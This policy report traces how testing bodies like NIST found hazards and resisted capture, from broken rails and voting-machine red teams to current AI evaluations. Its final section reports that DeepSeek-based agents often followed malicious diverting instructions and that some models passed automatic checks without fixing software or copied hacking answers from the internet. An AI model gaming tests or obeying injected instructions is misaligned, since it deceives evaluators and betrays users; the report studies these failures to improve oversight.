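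The Bureau already had chemists, physicists who could measure very high temperatures, and a division that tested structural materials. It hired Simon Ingberg, a structural engineer at a construction company, to plan the programme. His team built furnaces for testing wall panels, put up columns and parts of buildings to destroy them, and burned abandoned buildings in downtown Washington until one fire nearly got out of control and local officials refused to allow any more. They also produced a standard curve of furnace temperature against time, covering up to eight hours, so that a tester could rate a wall or a column by how many hours it survived. The Bureau did not publish its summary of recommended minimum requirements until 1931, 17 years after Congress authorised the study, but it supplied data to cities and insurers before then.

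### Broken rails

On 30 December 1911 a passenger train left the track near Sharon, North Dakota, and five people died. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated the railways, sent the broken rail to the Bureau. James Howard, the Bureau's engineer-physicist, found a split nearly eight feet long in the head of the rail, where the wheels run. He also found thin seams left in the steel by manufacture. A seam in the rail's base had probably started the final break.

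The rail had been on the track since 1906, and according to the Interstate Commerce Commission's *Report of Accident on the Great Northern Railway near Sharon, N Dak* (1912), it would have passed the usual acceptance tests. Inspectors normally bent a sample of rail lengthwise, along the seams, and when Howard did the same, the steel stretched as it should. When he bent it crosswise, it snapped with almost no stretching. Drop tests, which check how a rail withstands a blow, did not reveal the seams either. The chemical check was also unreliable, because the manufacturer analysed only one sample from each batch of steel, and the carbon content of this single rail varied from 0.37 to 0.77 per cent.

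These acceptance tests were a form of conformity assessment. They correctly checked whether rails met the purchase specification, but the specification did not cover the hazard. Howard found it because he had the whole broken rail and could examine it however he liked. He pointed out that the seams were already known, since congressional documents had discussed them in 1908 and 1909.

The ICC published his findings on 4 May 1912, a little over four months after the accident. A second investigation, of a derailment in Alabama, took more than ten months, from October 1912 to August 1913. Both took much less time than the three years Stratton had needed to set up the Bureau. This is good evidence for the option version, though the ICC might have found another laboratory to examine a rail if the Bureau had not existed.

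Commercial work had also given the Bureau some of the expertise it needed. For years it had tested metal goods the government bought, from wire to boilers and girders, which had led its staff to study the chemistry and mechanics of metals. George Burgess, who ran its high-temperature work, had become interested in how steel behaves as it heats and cools. The broader programme on rails still needed separate funding, which Congress began to provide in 1912. The Bureau made Burgess's group a full division the following year, as the programme got under way.

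His division examined failed parts from the ICC and the railways. Bureau staff also inspected track in the field and found up to four or five hidden cracks in a single mile. The Sharon rail failed along lengthwise seams, so NIST's official history overgeneralizes when it reports transverse fissures (internal cracks running across the rail) in every rail failure.

One attempt to reuse a commercial instrument failed. In 1909 Charles Burrows, a Bureau physicist, developed a permeameter, a device that measures the magnetic properties of iron and steel. The Bureau used it to prepare reference bars that it sold to makers of electrical equipment. Burrows became convinced that magnetism could also reveal flaws inside steel without destroying it, and during the rail investigation his group tried to detect the hidden fissures magnetically. The early results looked so promising that he left the Bureau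 in 1918 to start a company. Other Bureau staff then found little real correlation between magnetic and mechanical properties. They kept trying for almost a decade, with mostly inconclusive results, and the company closed when Burrows died in 1925.

Burrows's instrument worked well enough for its original purpose to become a standard tool for a time. It failed as a test for the hazard because what it measured was only loosely related to the hazard. An AI benchmark could fail in the same way, even after a promising first experiment.

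### How much of the fall in accidents was the Bureau's doing?

The ICC counted 41,578 derailments from broken rails, wheels, flanges and axles between 1902 and 1912, roughly 4,000 a year. According to the official history, accidents "from these causes" fell by more than two-thirds from 1921 to 1930, as better steel went into rails and rolling stock. A footnote in the same history gives figures that count something broader, which makes the Bureau's success less clear.

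| Year | Collisions and derailments from all causes |
|---|---|
| 1902–12 (annual average) | 13,000 |
| 1918 and 1919 (each year) | 25,000 |
| 1920 | more than 36,000 |
| 1930 | 12,313 |

The total fell by about two-thirds from its peak in 1920, and by about 5 per cent from its average before the First World War. Most of the decline in the 1920s therefore reversed a rise that had begun during the Bureau's investigation. The figures also include collisions, many of which better steel could not have prevented, and are not adjusted for changes in traffic. The 13,000 figure is uncertain too, because the main text of the history gives almost the same number for deaths and injuries a year.

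Other things were changing too. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones Safety* lists laws passed between 1910 and 1920 that gave the ICC power over accident investigations, locomotive boilers, whole locomotives and signals. A reviewer quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online summarises the explanation in Aldrich's history of railroad safety as a mixture of market pressures, technology and public sentiment. The hidden fissures also persisted. The *Report of the Engineer-Physicist* on a June 1928 derailment in Kansas identifies them as the apparent cause of the break in a rail rolled in 1916.

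The Bureau explained why certain rails broke and why the acceptance tests missed the problem. It probably also helped steelmakers produce better rails, since they cooperated in the research and had no uniform practice before it. These figures can't show how much of the fall was due to the Bureau. An estimate would need yearly counts of derailments caused only by broken rails, adjusted for traffic and separated by whether the rails were made before or after the steelmakers changed their methods.

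### Face recognition

Developers voluntarily submit their algorithms to NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers don't have. By 2019 the programme was about 20 years old, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) used the programme to measure how errors differed between demographic groups. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were police mugshots, photographs from visa and immigration-benefit applications, and photographs of travellers at the US border.

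The researchers already had nearly everything they needed: the algorithms, the means to run them at scale, and image collections that included each person's age and sex. Only the mugshots recorded race, so for the other images they used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively low long-distance immigration.

Grother and his colleagues also had to choose how to count errors. A face recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the system declares a match. A false positive occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a false negative when two photographs of the same person score below it. Almost all operators use one threshold for everybody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threshold produces one false positive in 100,000 comparisons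 among people from one country and one in 1,000 among people from another. Many academic researchers fix the false positive rate for each group and then compare false negatives. This amounts to giving the second group a stricter threshold, so the hundredfold difference disappears from the results. Grother and his colleagues kept the threshold the same for every group and reported both kinds of error.

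False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. On the immigration application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

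Grother and colleagues found demographic differences in most of the algorithms they tested. They noted an important exception for some algorithms, which showed undetectable differences between groups when searching for one face in a database. The Security Industry Association emphasised this exception, saying that the most accurate technologies showed "undetectable" differences.

The pressure to run the study came from outside NIST. Grother and colleagues cite a Georgetown University report on police use of face recognition and several later studies of bias. They note that two of the most widely cited studies had tested software that guesses a person's gender, which is a different task from recognising who the person is. The critics had identified a plausible problem but had not measured it in face recognition. NIST could measure it within about two years of the best-known study because its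 test was already running. A team starting from scratch would have had to persuade 99 developers to share software and several agencies to share photographs. Of the cases here, this is the clearest success for the by-product version.

The study had no legal force, since NIST is not a regulator. Any legal consequence had to come from a legislature, a court or an agency with power over purchases. Grother and colleagues wrote for policymakers, developers and operators, and advised each operator to measure the accuracy of its own algorithm on its own images. Many of the algorithms they tested were prototypes, so an agency could not assume that its installed version would perform the same way.

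### Voting machines

California required voting machines to pass a conformity assessment, in which laboratories tested them against federal standards and the state then decided whether to certify them. Counties bought the machines but could use only certified models, according to ABC News' *California Report Slams E-Voting System Security*.

In 2007 Debra Bowen, California's Secretary of State, commissioned the University of California to re-examine certified voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Each review team was to have about seven members. Her office said publicly that the teams would include some security experts who had never worked with voting machines, to ensure a fresh look (California Secretary of State, 2007). The teams would read the documents, study the source code and carry out red team testing, in which experts try to break into a system as an attacker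 would. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* lists a separate examination of whether voters with disabilities could use the machines.

The red teams showed that they could compromise the security of all three systems (Bishop, 2007, *Overview of Red Team Reports*). The University of California, Santa Barbara says its red team worked for only a little over four weeks. Matt Blaze, who led the study of Sequoia's source code, wrote that all three manufacturers' software had deep weaknesses and that the built-in protections "simply don't work properly" (quoted in Schneier, *More on the California Voting Machine Review*).

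Blaze's remark helps to explain how the machines could have passed earlier tests. To write a checklist, someone has to turn a general aim such as "keep intruders out" into items that any laboratory can check in the same way. An item might require the machine to ask for a password or encrypt its records, and the laboratory confirms only that the feature exists. An attacker looks for a feature that is badly built, or for two small weaknesses that become serious when combined. There are far too many possible combinations for a checklist to cover, and a standard can't include weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Howard had run into the same problem with the rail, which passed every test in the specification.

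A checklist has advantages for certification because two laboratories should reach the same verdict and a manufacturer knows in advance what it must do to pass. The results of open-ended testing depend on who does it and how much time they have. If the Santa Barbara team had found nothing in four weeks, that would have been weak evidence that the machine was secure. Bishop complained that the reviewers had too little time.

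The manufacturers objected to the test conditions. Bishop's teams were to make no assumptions about safeguards outside the machines, such as county procedures for protecting them. The results therefore showed what an attacker could do to a machine without such safeguards, but not that anybody had tampered with an election or how likely an attack was to succeed on election day. Critics called the red team tests "unrealistic". Blaze replied that the source code reviews addressed many of those criticisms by tracing the successful attacks to faults in the software.

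Bowen released the main findings on 27 July 2007, and a week later her office withdrew its approval of the machines. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* document list includes later conditional approvals. A fourth manufacturer, Election Systems & Software, had given access to its system too late for the summer review. Los Angeles County used the company's machines, and ABC News reported that Bowen would not say whether the county might be left without certified equipment for the February 2008 election. Her office reviewed the system in autumn 2007 and approved it conditionally in January 2008.

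Federal rules changed much more slowly. In August 2007 an advisory committee, with technical support from NIST, proposed new federal voting guidelines that included open-ended vulnerability testing. The US Election Assistance Commission, which issues the guidelines, did not adopt that draft as it stood, and its next complete rewrite of the guidelines came in 2021.

### Finding a hazard and acting on it

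In every case, testers produced useful findings long before anyone had removed the hazard, and the second interval varied much more than the first.

| Case | What prompted the work | First useful result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hose couplings | Baltimore fire, February 1904 | National standard, 1905 | 700 cities conformed by 1924 |
| Fire resistance | City fires, then money from Congress in 1914 | Data for cities and insurers over the following years | Summary of recommended requirements, 1931 |
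| Rails | Derailment, December 1911 | Cause of the break, May 1912 | Hidden fissures still a likely cause of a derailment in 1928 |
| Face recognition | Outside studies of bias, especially in 2018 | Differences measured, December 2019 | No binding result from NIST |
| Voting machines | State review, from May 2007 | Flaws demonstrated, July 2007 | Approval withdrawn a week later |

California acted fastest because its certification law already gave the Secretary of State power over voting machines. She could set new conditions, and a manufacturer that refused to cooperate risked losing its customers in the state. The old commercial testing system contributed this legal authority but little else. The experts came mainly from universities, and they succeeded partly because their methods differed from the certifiers'.

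The Bureau was in nearly the opposite position, with a good laboratory but no power over anyone who ignored it. This limited its electrical safety code, as it had its hose couplings. The Bureau proposed a national code in 1915, after work that began with a request from the mining industry, but by 1920 fewer than half the states had adopted any part of it. On railways, the ICC held the legal powers and could send the Bureau its evidence, so the partnership worked fairly well. A country could arrange AI testing the same way, with a measurement agency that examines models and a separate body that can demand them.

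The Bureau's hazard research on rails and fire also depended on separate funding from Congress, not just on the skills of its staff. When the Bureau tested materials for government purchasers, the work usually led to research that helped manufacturers, such as research on quality control, new uses for a product, or even uses for waste. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, the hazard research was closer to layering than to conversion, since new programmes were added to the old ones and used their equipment. Anyone who cites the Bureau in favour of commercial measurement should therefore count the special appropriations as part of the cost.

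### Limits of the comparison

The historical sample strongly favours successes, as the Bureau's records show. In 1916 the Bureau carried out 217,400 tests and calibrations, most of them on materials, and its historian had no reason to describe the ones that never revealed a hazard. The official history does include Burrows's magnetic test, as a minor disappointment. Other failures may have left no record, especially where an agency never tried to adapt its tools, so three successes are not enough to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

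None of the hazards was catastrophic in the sense used here. The derailment at Sharon killed five people. Fires in that period killed thousands of people every year, but in many separate incidents, and investigators could learn from each one. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, and a compromised voting machine could change the result of an election, which is very serious but not mass harm.

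The testers also had something to examine directly. Howard had the pieces of the rail, NIST had millions of photographs of known people, and the red teams had the machines. Someone testing whether an AI system could help cause an epidemic has no past epidemic of that kind to examine and can't safely stage one, so they can use only proxy tasks.

The Bureau's work on fires and rails began after people had died, and the face recognition study began after outside researchers had warned of problems. Only the voting machine review came before any known disaster, and it happened because an elected official with legal authority decided to investigate. It is therefore the most relevant case for the option version, which depends on testing being redirected to hazards in time.

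## Historical cases: pressure on testers from industry and government

Debra Bowen could act on unwelcome findings about voting machines because the law gave her control of their certification. A laboratory that only measures has less protection when its results cost somebody money. In 1953 a Commerce Secretary dismissed the head of the National Bureau of Standards over the bureau's tests of a battery additive. In two later cases, on aircraft and cryptography, an interested party could influence the public body without a dismissal because the body depended on it for information or expertise.

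### A battery additive and a dismissed director

In 1947 Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, began selling AD-X2, a powder that he said would double or triple the life of a car battery. The Bureau had tested such additives since the early 1920s and had warned the public against them. Its chemists found that AD-X2 was another mixture of sodium and magnesium sulfates and did nothing for a battery. Ritchie insisted that his product was different and took his case to Congress. By early 1952, 29 members of Congress had contacted the Bureau about AD-X2, according to the American Physical Society (APS, 2024).

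Allen Astin, the acting director, tried to end the argument with a test based on Ritchie's procedure. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, half the batteries, chosen at random, received the additive, and only Astin knew which. Afterwards, a panel that included Ritchie's people inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and couldn't tell them apart. Ritchie rejected the result because he denied having agreed to a change in the rule about adding water. The two sides had made that change a few days before the test without writing it down.

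A Senate committee on small business then asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for its own tests. These seemed to show that AD-X2 had several effects, but the researchers had used very dilute acid, which a battery contains only when it is nearly flat. The Bureau could reproduce one of the eight findings, that treated cells formed smaller bubbles. In its press release, the committee presented the tests as proof that AD-X2 worked and left out a comment by one of the MIT professors, who could not say that the effect had any benefit in normal use.

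The change of government in 1953 helped Ritchie. Sinclair Weeks, the new Commerce Secretary, had sat on the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. On 24 February the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's tests, began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders marked "Fraudulent". Weeks helped get the order suspended three days later. In March his department stopped the Bureau from sending out information on battery additives, and an assistant secretary who had worked closely with Ritchie on an inquiry into the affair asked Astin to resign. Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective", because it discounted "the play of the market place".

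Scientific societies protested, and nearly 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. The Bureau's head of weapons research warned that resignations there would set back the country's guided missile programme. Weeks wanted a review, but the president of the National Academy of Sciences refused to organise it unless Astin stayed in the meantime. Weeks gave way the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect, and in August he made the reinstatement permanent. That autumn the Academy's reviewers called the Bureau's battery work excellent and AD-X2 "without merit".

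The scientists saved the director's job, but they did not get the government to uphold the Bureau's finding. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order in August 1953, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint against Ritchie in 1956. The Commerce Department apparently never lifted its ban on distributing the Bureau's reports about battery additives. The historian Martin (2025) concludes in *Political currents* that the scientists' victory was political and institutional, and did not depend on convincing the government that the Bureau was right about the product.

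The affair also affected what the Bureau was willing to test. Product tests for regulators had cost only $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05 per cent of the budget, but they had put the whole agency at risk. A review committee under Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended that the Commerce Secretary share responsibility for policy on commercial product tests. The Bureau eventually gave up such tests. This is a bad sign for the option version of the claim, because after a fight an agency is most likely to drop the work that produces unwelcome findings.

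On Kelly's recommendation, the Bureau also lost its missile and fuze divisions, with about 2,000 staff. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome* attributes the transfer partly to AD-X2, while *The Crucial Decade*, also from NIST, puts more weight on the Korean War, when military-funded weapons work crowded out the Bureau's basic research. The war is the better explanation, since Kelly's committee objected to the weapons work for reasons unrelated to batteries. Still, some of the staff whose resignations the government had most feared in April no longer worked for the Bureau by October, so a later director in Astin's position would have had less to bargain with.

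Ritchie's side argued that the battery industry had captured the Bureau. Keith Laidler, a chemist who advised Ritchie, said that the Bureau's long association with battery manufacturers had left its staff "psychologically incapable" of giving AD-X2 a fair trial. A member of the Senate committee's staff took the manufacturers' opposition as a sign that the product worked. Astin's test was a good answer to the charge of bias, because the testers didn't know which batteries contained the additive and so couldn't favour either group. An AI laboratory could similarly hide the developer's name from the people who score a model's answers, though some models would be easy to recognise.

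### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before airlines can fly it. It delegates much of the checking to engineers who work for the manufacturer, such as Boeing, but act on the FAA's behalf. This saves the agency from hiring a second set of specialists for every design and gives the work to people who know the aircraft well. It also means that the FAA hears about some problems only if one of the manufacturer's employees decides to report them.

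The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people (House Transportation Committee, *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*, 2020). In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) contains the most detailed criticism of the FAA. Krisher (2020), in *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for ‘horrific culmination’ of failures*, notes that staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, so it is not a neutral finding. The report blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

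The committee found "inherent conflicts of interest" in delegation and several cases in which Boeing's authorised representatives kept safety information from the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. In 2016, for example, one representative raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four. The committee called it inexcusable that Boeing withheld the result, but accepted that no rule had required Boeing to disclose it.

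The correction came quickly compared with the other cases, but only after the worst damage had been done. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again 20 months later. The FAA promised to work on the improvements identified in the committee's report, and said it was already changing its processes and culture after internal and independent reviews. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it.

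The FAA had the legal authority that AI testers lack. It could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but that power was of limited use because the agency didn't know about the problem. If a legislature required catastrophic-risk testing but let developers' own staff do most of it, the government could end up in the same position, with the power to veto but no independent evidence of when to use it. AI developers' greater expertise is a strong practical argument for such delegation, as Boeing's was.

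### A cryptographic standard supplied by a security agency

NIST also publishes standards for cryptography. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers a computer will use can work out its secret keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several methods for generating random numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects US government communications and breaks into those of other countries.

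The method made a hidden weakness possible. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which mathematicians can define the addition of points and so the multiplication of a point by a whole number. Each step goes as follows:

1. The generator computes *sQ* and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate.
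2. It computes *sP* and takes the horizontal coordinate of that point as its next secret number.

Nobody has a practical way to compute *s* from *sQ*. But suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. Then *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, so multiplying the output point by *d* gives the next secret number and, from it, all later output. In the standard's most common setting, the generator drops only 16 bits of each coordinate, so an attacker who knows *d* needs to try at most 65,536 possibilities.

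Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this possibility publicly in 2007, but NIST left the method in the standard. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the weakness was deliberate. NIST then told everyone to stop using the method and reopened the standard for comment. Kelsey (2014), a NIST cryptographer, recounts this response in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* and writes that, in retrospect, NIST had many reasons to reject or modify the method. NIST withdrew it in 2014.

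Outside experts who reviewed the failure for NIST's advisory committee found that NIST had too little in-house expertise in parts of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014). The committee advised NIST to hire more cryptographers and involve academia and industry more. NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but it "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted", in a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *NIST releases report on cryptography expertise*. Federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA, so NIST could not simply end the relationship.

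The damage is hard to estimate because predicting a key leaves little evidence, and nobody has shown publicly that the NSA kept *d*. NIST did lose trust, which matters a great deal to an agency whose standards are mostly voluntary outside government. The correction came seven years after the first public warning about the mechanism and depended on Snowden's leak, without which the method might have stayed in the standard much longer.

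A testing body can come to serve another part of the government, although the usual theory of capture concerns industry. The Bureau understood batteries better than Ritchie's supporters did, so they needed political power to overcome it. NIST's cryptographers were in a weaker position because the NSA knew more than they did. Commercial measurement therefore has one indirect benefit for risk testing, because any work that builds in-house expertise makes a public body harder to mislead. The Bureau's knowledge of batteries came largely from decades of routine testing. However, the expertise has to be in the right subject, since a specialist in office benchmarks can't check a security agency's advice on cyberattack.

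### How outsiders can influence AI testing now

Developers decide how much most AI testers may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers usually grant deeper access under a private contract, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Negative findings may be softened or left out without readers being able to tell. The paper covers outside assessors in general, and some of its contributors work for organisations that would gain from a larger auditing industry. Its description of access is still consistent with the US centre's position, since the centre also tests closed models only by agreement.

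A developer that dislikes one tester can also turn to another. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms but can limit those firms' access or stop using them. In the same article, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role is left for government testing if the largest companies can use their own evaluators. The centre's mandate as industry's main point of contact adds to the difficulty, because the centre could lose a company's cooperation by issuing a severe report.

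Donations could become another channel for industry pressure. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies, philanthropies and others could support parts of NIST, including the US centre. IFP recommends using it to fund fellowships and large public-private partnerships, and says Congress would still have to fund the centre's core work. That limit is useful, but donations could still give a developer influence. A hypothetical $5 million gift from one developer would add a third to the centre's budget of about $15 million. A researcher on a developer-funded fellowship may also hope to work for that developer afterwards.

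The Bureau's history shows how outside money can change an agency even when the donor has no interest in any particular result. By 1953 weapons programmes made up more than half its budget, and its basic research had shrunk while they grew. Even after those programmes were transferred out, the Bureau received more than three times as much money from other agencies as it did directly from Congress. Congressman Prince Preston of Georgia complained that this left Congress with little control over the Bureau's spending. Donations could similarly protect an AI testing centre from a hostile legislature, but they would make it harder for a friendly one to keep the centre on risk testing.

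Government influence is at least as plausible as industry influence. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought a closer connection with the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The account rests on anonymous sources and doesn't identify any finding that the White House changed. But Weeks dismissed Astin using only ordinary authority over a Commerce Department agency, and NIST is still in that department.

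NIST's problem with the NSA could also recur. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticizes this arrangement because outsiders could not catch errors. The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattack, so excluding it would make the tests worse. But it might also want to use some of the capabilities it is meant to assess.

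### Reasons to expect less influence

Some developers have asked for a stronger public tester. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press, and Anthropic asked for more spending on NIST as early as 2023. These requests are some evidence of good faith, because a company that wanted to escape scrutiny would have little reason to make them. But such a company might want favourable reports from a well-funded tester that can't block a release, so support for more funding is weaker evidence than support for giving the tester the power to block releases.

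Cooperation also gives testers more access, including to models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which an outsider with an ordinary account can't test. A tester that refused all voluntary agreements would be more independent but would learn less about the most dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping this access while limiting companies' influence by having assessors disclose financial ties, work on standard terms and observe a waiting period when moving between the industry and auditing. They also want research into payment methods that make assessors less dependent on the companies they assess.

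The Federation of American Scientists, which led the protests over Astin in 1953, has a more specific proposal. It wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors under the executive order. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for government sponsors under agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. They already have secure premises and technical staff, which should keep the extra cost and delay manageable. Federal agencies would still make the final decision about each model.

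This would remove developers' money from the assessment, but the assessors would still need developers' models. It would also do less to solve the NSA problem than it appears to, because the centres would be checking a process run by agencies they already work with. Those working relationships are one of the arguments for choosing the centres, but a centre that contradicted an agency might risk future contracts. Even so, a second group of experts who can see the classified evidence is better than none. The main criticism from reviewers of NIST's cryptography programme was that it had no such group in-house.

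### Capture or exposure to it

The historical cases meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture to different degrees, if the NSA counts as an interested party.

| Case | Shift away from the public interest | Evidence that an interested party sought it | Plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-X2 | The Commerce Department suppressed a correct finding | Ritchie campaigned for it openly | His allies in Congress and the department carried it out |
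| 737 MAX | The FAA certified an unsafe aircraft | Boeing withheld information, but may not have sought weaker oversight as such | The FAA relied on Boeing's staff |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | NIST kept a method with a known possible weakness | Leaked documents suggest that the NSA wanted the weakness | NIST relied on the NSA's expertise |
| US centre in 2026 | Disputed | No public evidence | Unknown |

The AD-X2 case best meets the test for capture, although the captured body was the Commerce Department, not the Bureau. The most suspicious event at the US centre is that it stopped publishing its research in 2026. That may or may not have harmed the public interest, but there is no public evidence that developers asked for it, and the centre would also have stopped publishing if the White House had wanted secrecy for its own reasons.

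On this evidence, AI testing is seriously exposed to capture, because developers control access and the government can replace the centre's leaders. Nobody has shown that it has been captured, but the lack of proof also reflects how little outsiders can see. Historians can trace Ritchie's influence through letters, hearings and the department's own orders, and the NSA's role became clear only after a leak. The texts of the centre's agreements with developers, and any correspondence about its decision to stop publishing, would be much better evidence than the fact that it works closely with the industry.

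## Experiments: do test tools and benchmark scores carry over to dangerous capabilities?

Even a testing body that resists outside pressure needs tools that can test for dangerous capabilities. The US centre's published assessments of Chinese AI models include both product comparisons and security tests, so we can see which tools served both purposes.

### What the US centre reused

In September 2025 the centre, then called CAISI, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US models on 19 benchmarks. Some of the results would interest a buyer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that one US model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best on the 13 performance benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. On security, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models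 to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives enough detail to trace individual tools across tests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, with an open-source harness called Inspect. It used Inspect's built-in agent, which lets a model use a tool, read the result and decide what to do next. CAISI used this agent to test the model on translating programs from one programming language to another and on "capture the flag" contests, where players break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Each test had a budget of one million weighted tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and CAISI's weighting counts output in full and input at a fraction.) NIST reports the same agent and budgets for CAISI's tests of a later DeepSeek model.

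| Part | In product comparison | In security tests | How much carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task runner | Inspect's standard agent | The same agent, with a tuned version for writing exploits | Nearly all |
| Log review | Finds programming answers that a model copied | Finds hacking answers that a model looked up | Nearly all |
| Scoring | Share of hidden test cases that a program passes | Flags captured, or the power of an exploit | Little, since each task needs its own rule |
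| Statistics | One scale for overall ability | The same formula, fitted separately to cyber tasks | All of the method |

The statistical method comes from scoring school and university exams. If model *i* has ability *θᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty *δⱼ*, the probability that the model solves the task is *σ*(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*), where *σ* is a function that converts any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model with that lead would have a 91% chance on a task that the weaker model solves half the time. The formula works equally well for accounting and cyberattack tasks, but it assumes that a single number can summarise a model's ability across all the tasks used to fit it.

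CAISI also built a tool that uses a language model to search its old test logs for cheating. The same search worked on the same kind of log for both programming and hacking tests. CAISI found five programming tasks in which OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the automatic checks without properly fixing the software. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, it found four solutions that came from answers on the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

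In this case, methods and tools mostly passed from safety testing to product comparison, the reverse of what the by-product version describes. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote Inspect for safety testing and released it in 2024. The US centre's own methods also began in safety testing. Its joint test of OpenAI's o1 with the British institute (US AISI, 2024), done before the centre had its commercial name, already included Cybench, rules for scoring agents, a review of transcripts and a section on uncertainty. Money for risk testing therefore helped pay for tools that were later used to compare products.

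That doesn't rule out the by-product version, since a harness that can be adapted from risk testing to product comparison can presumably be adapted the other way. But it weakens the case for paying for commercial measurement to get a harness. Inspect is free, and AISI has since published a toolkit for isolating agents, a transcript analysis tool and parts of its engineering system. On Cohen and Levinthal's argument, commercial experience then adds little, except probably practice at running these tools without mistakes.

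### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

Statistics is the best example of ordinary measurement work that risk testers can use. NIST's *New Report* summarises a guide, NIST AI 800-3, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on the particular questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (how well it would do on all questions of that kind). Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a different sample of questions might have reversed their order. A risk tester nearly always needs generalized accuracy, since an attacker isn't limited to the tasks in the test.

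NIST demonstrated its methods on 22 language models and three common benchmarks, none of them about weapons or hacking. The methods don't depend on the subject, so an agency that learned them by ranking chatbots could immediately use them to measure cyberattack capabilities.

Its guidance on running benchmarks is more limited. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft is for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or evaluate AI, and covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. CAISI acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and said it expected to publish guidelines for other types of test. It based the practices partly on its experience of evaluating frontier models with US developers, so here too some of the expertise came from the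 more demanding work.

A guide to benchmark practice from an international network of government testing bodies draws a similar boundary by excluding red-team testing and evaluations of agents (NAAIMES, 2026). It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, but that agent tests raise further questions about reliability, the software around the model and how the agent's sandbox is configured. These are large exclusions for someone who wants to test for cyberattack or loss of control. A laboratory that could do only what the guide covers would have the same weakness as the certifiers of California's voting machines, who checked the machines' features but did not try to attack the machines.

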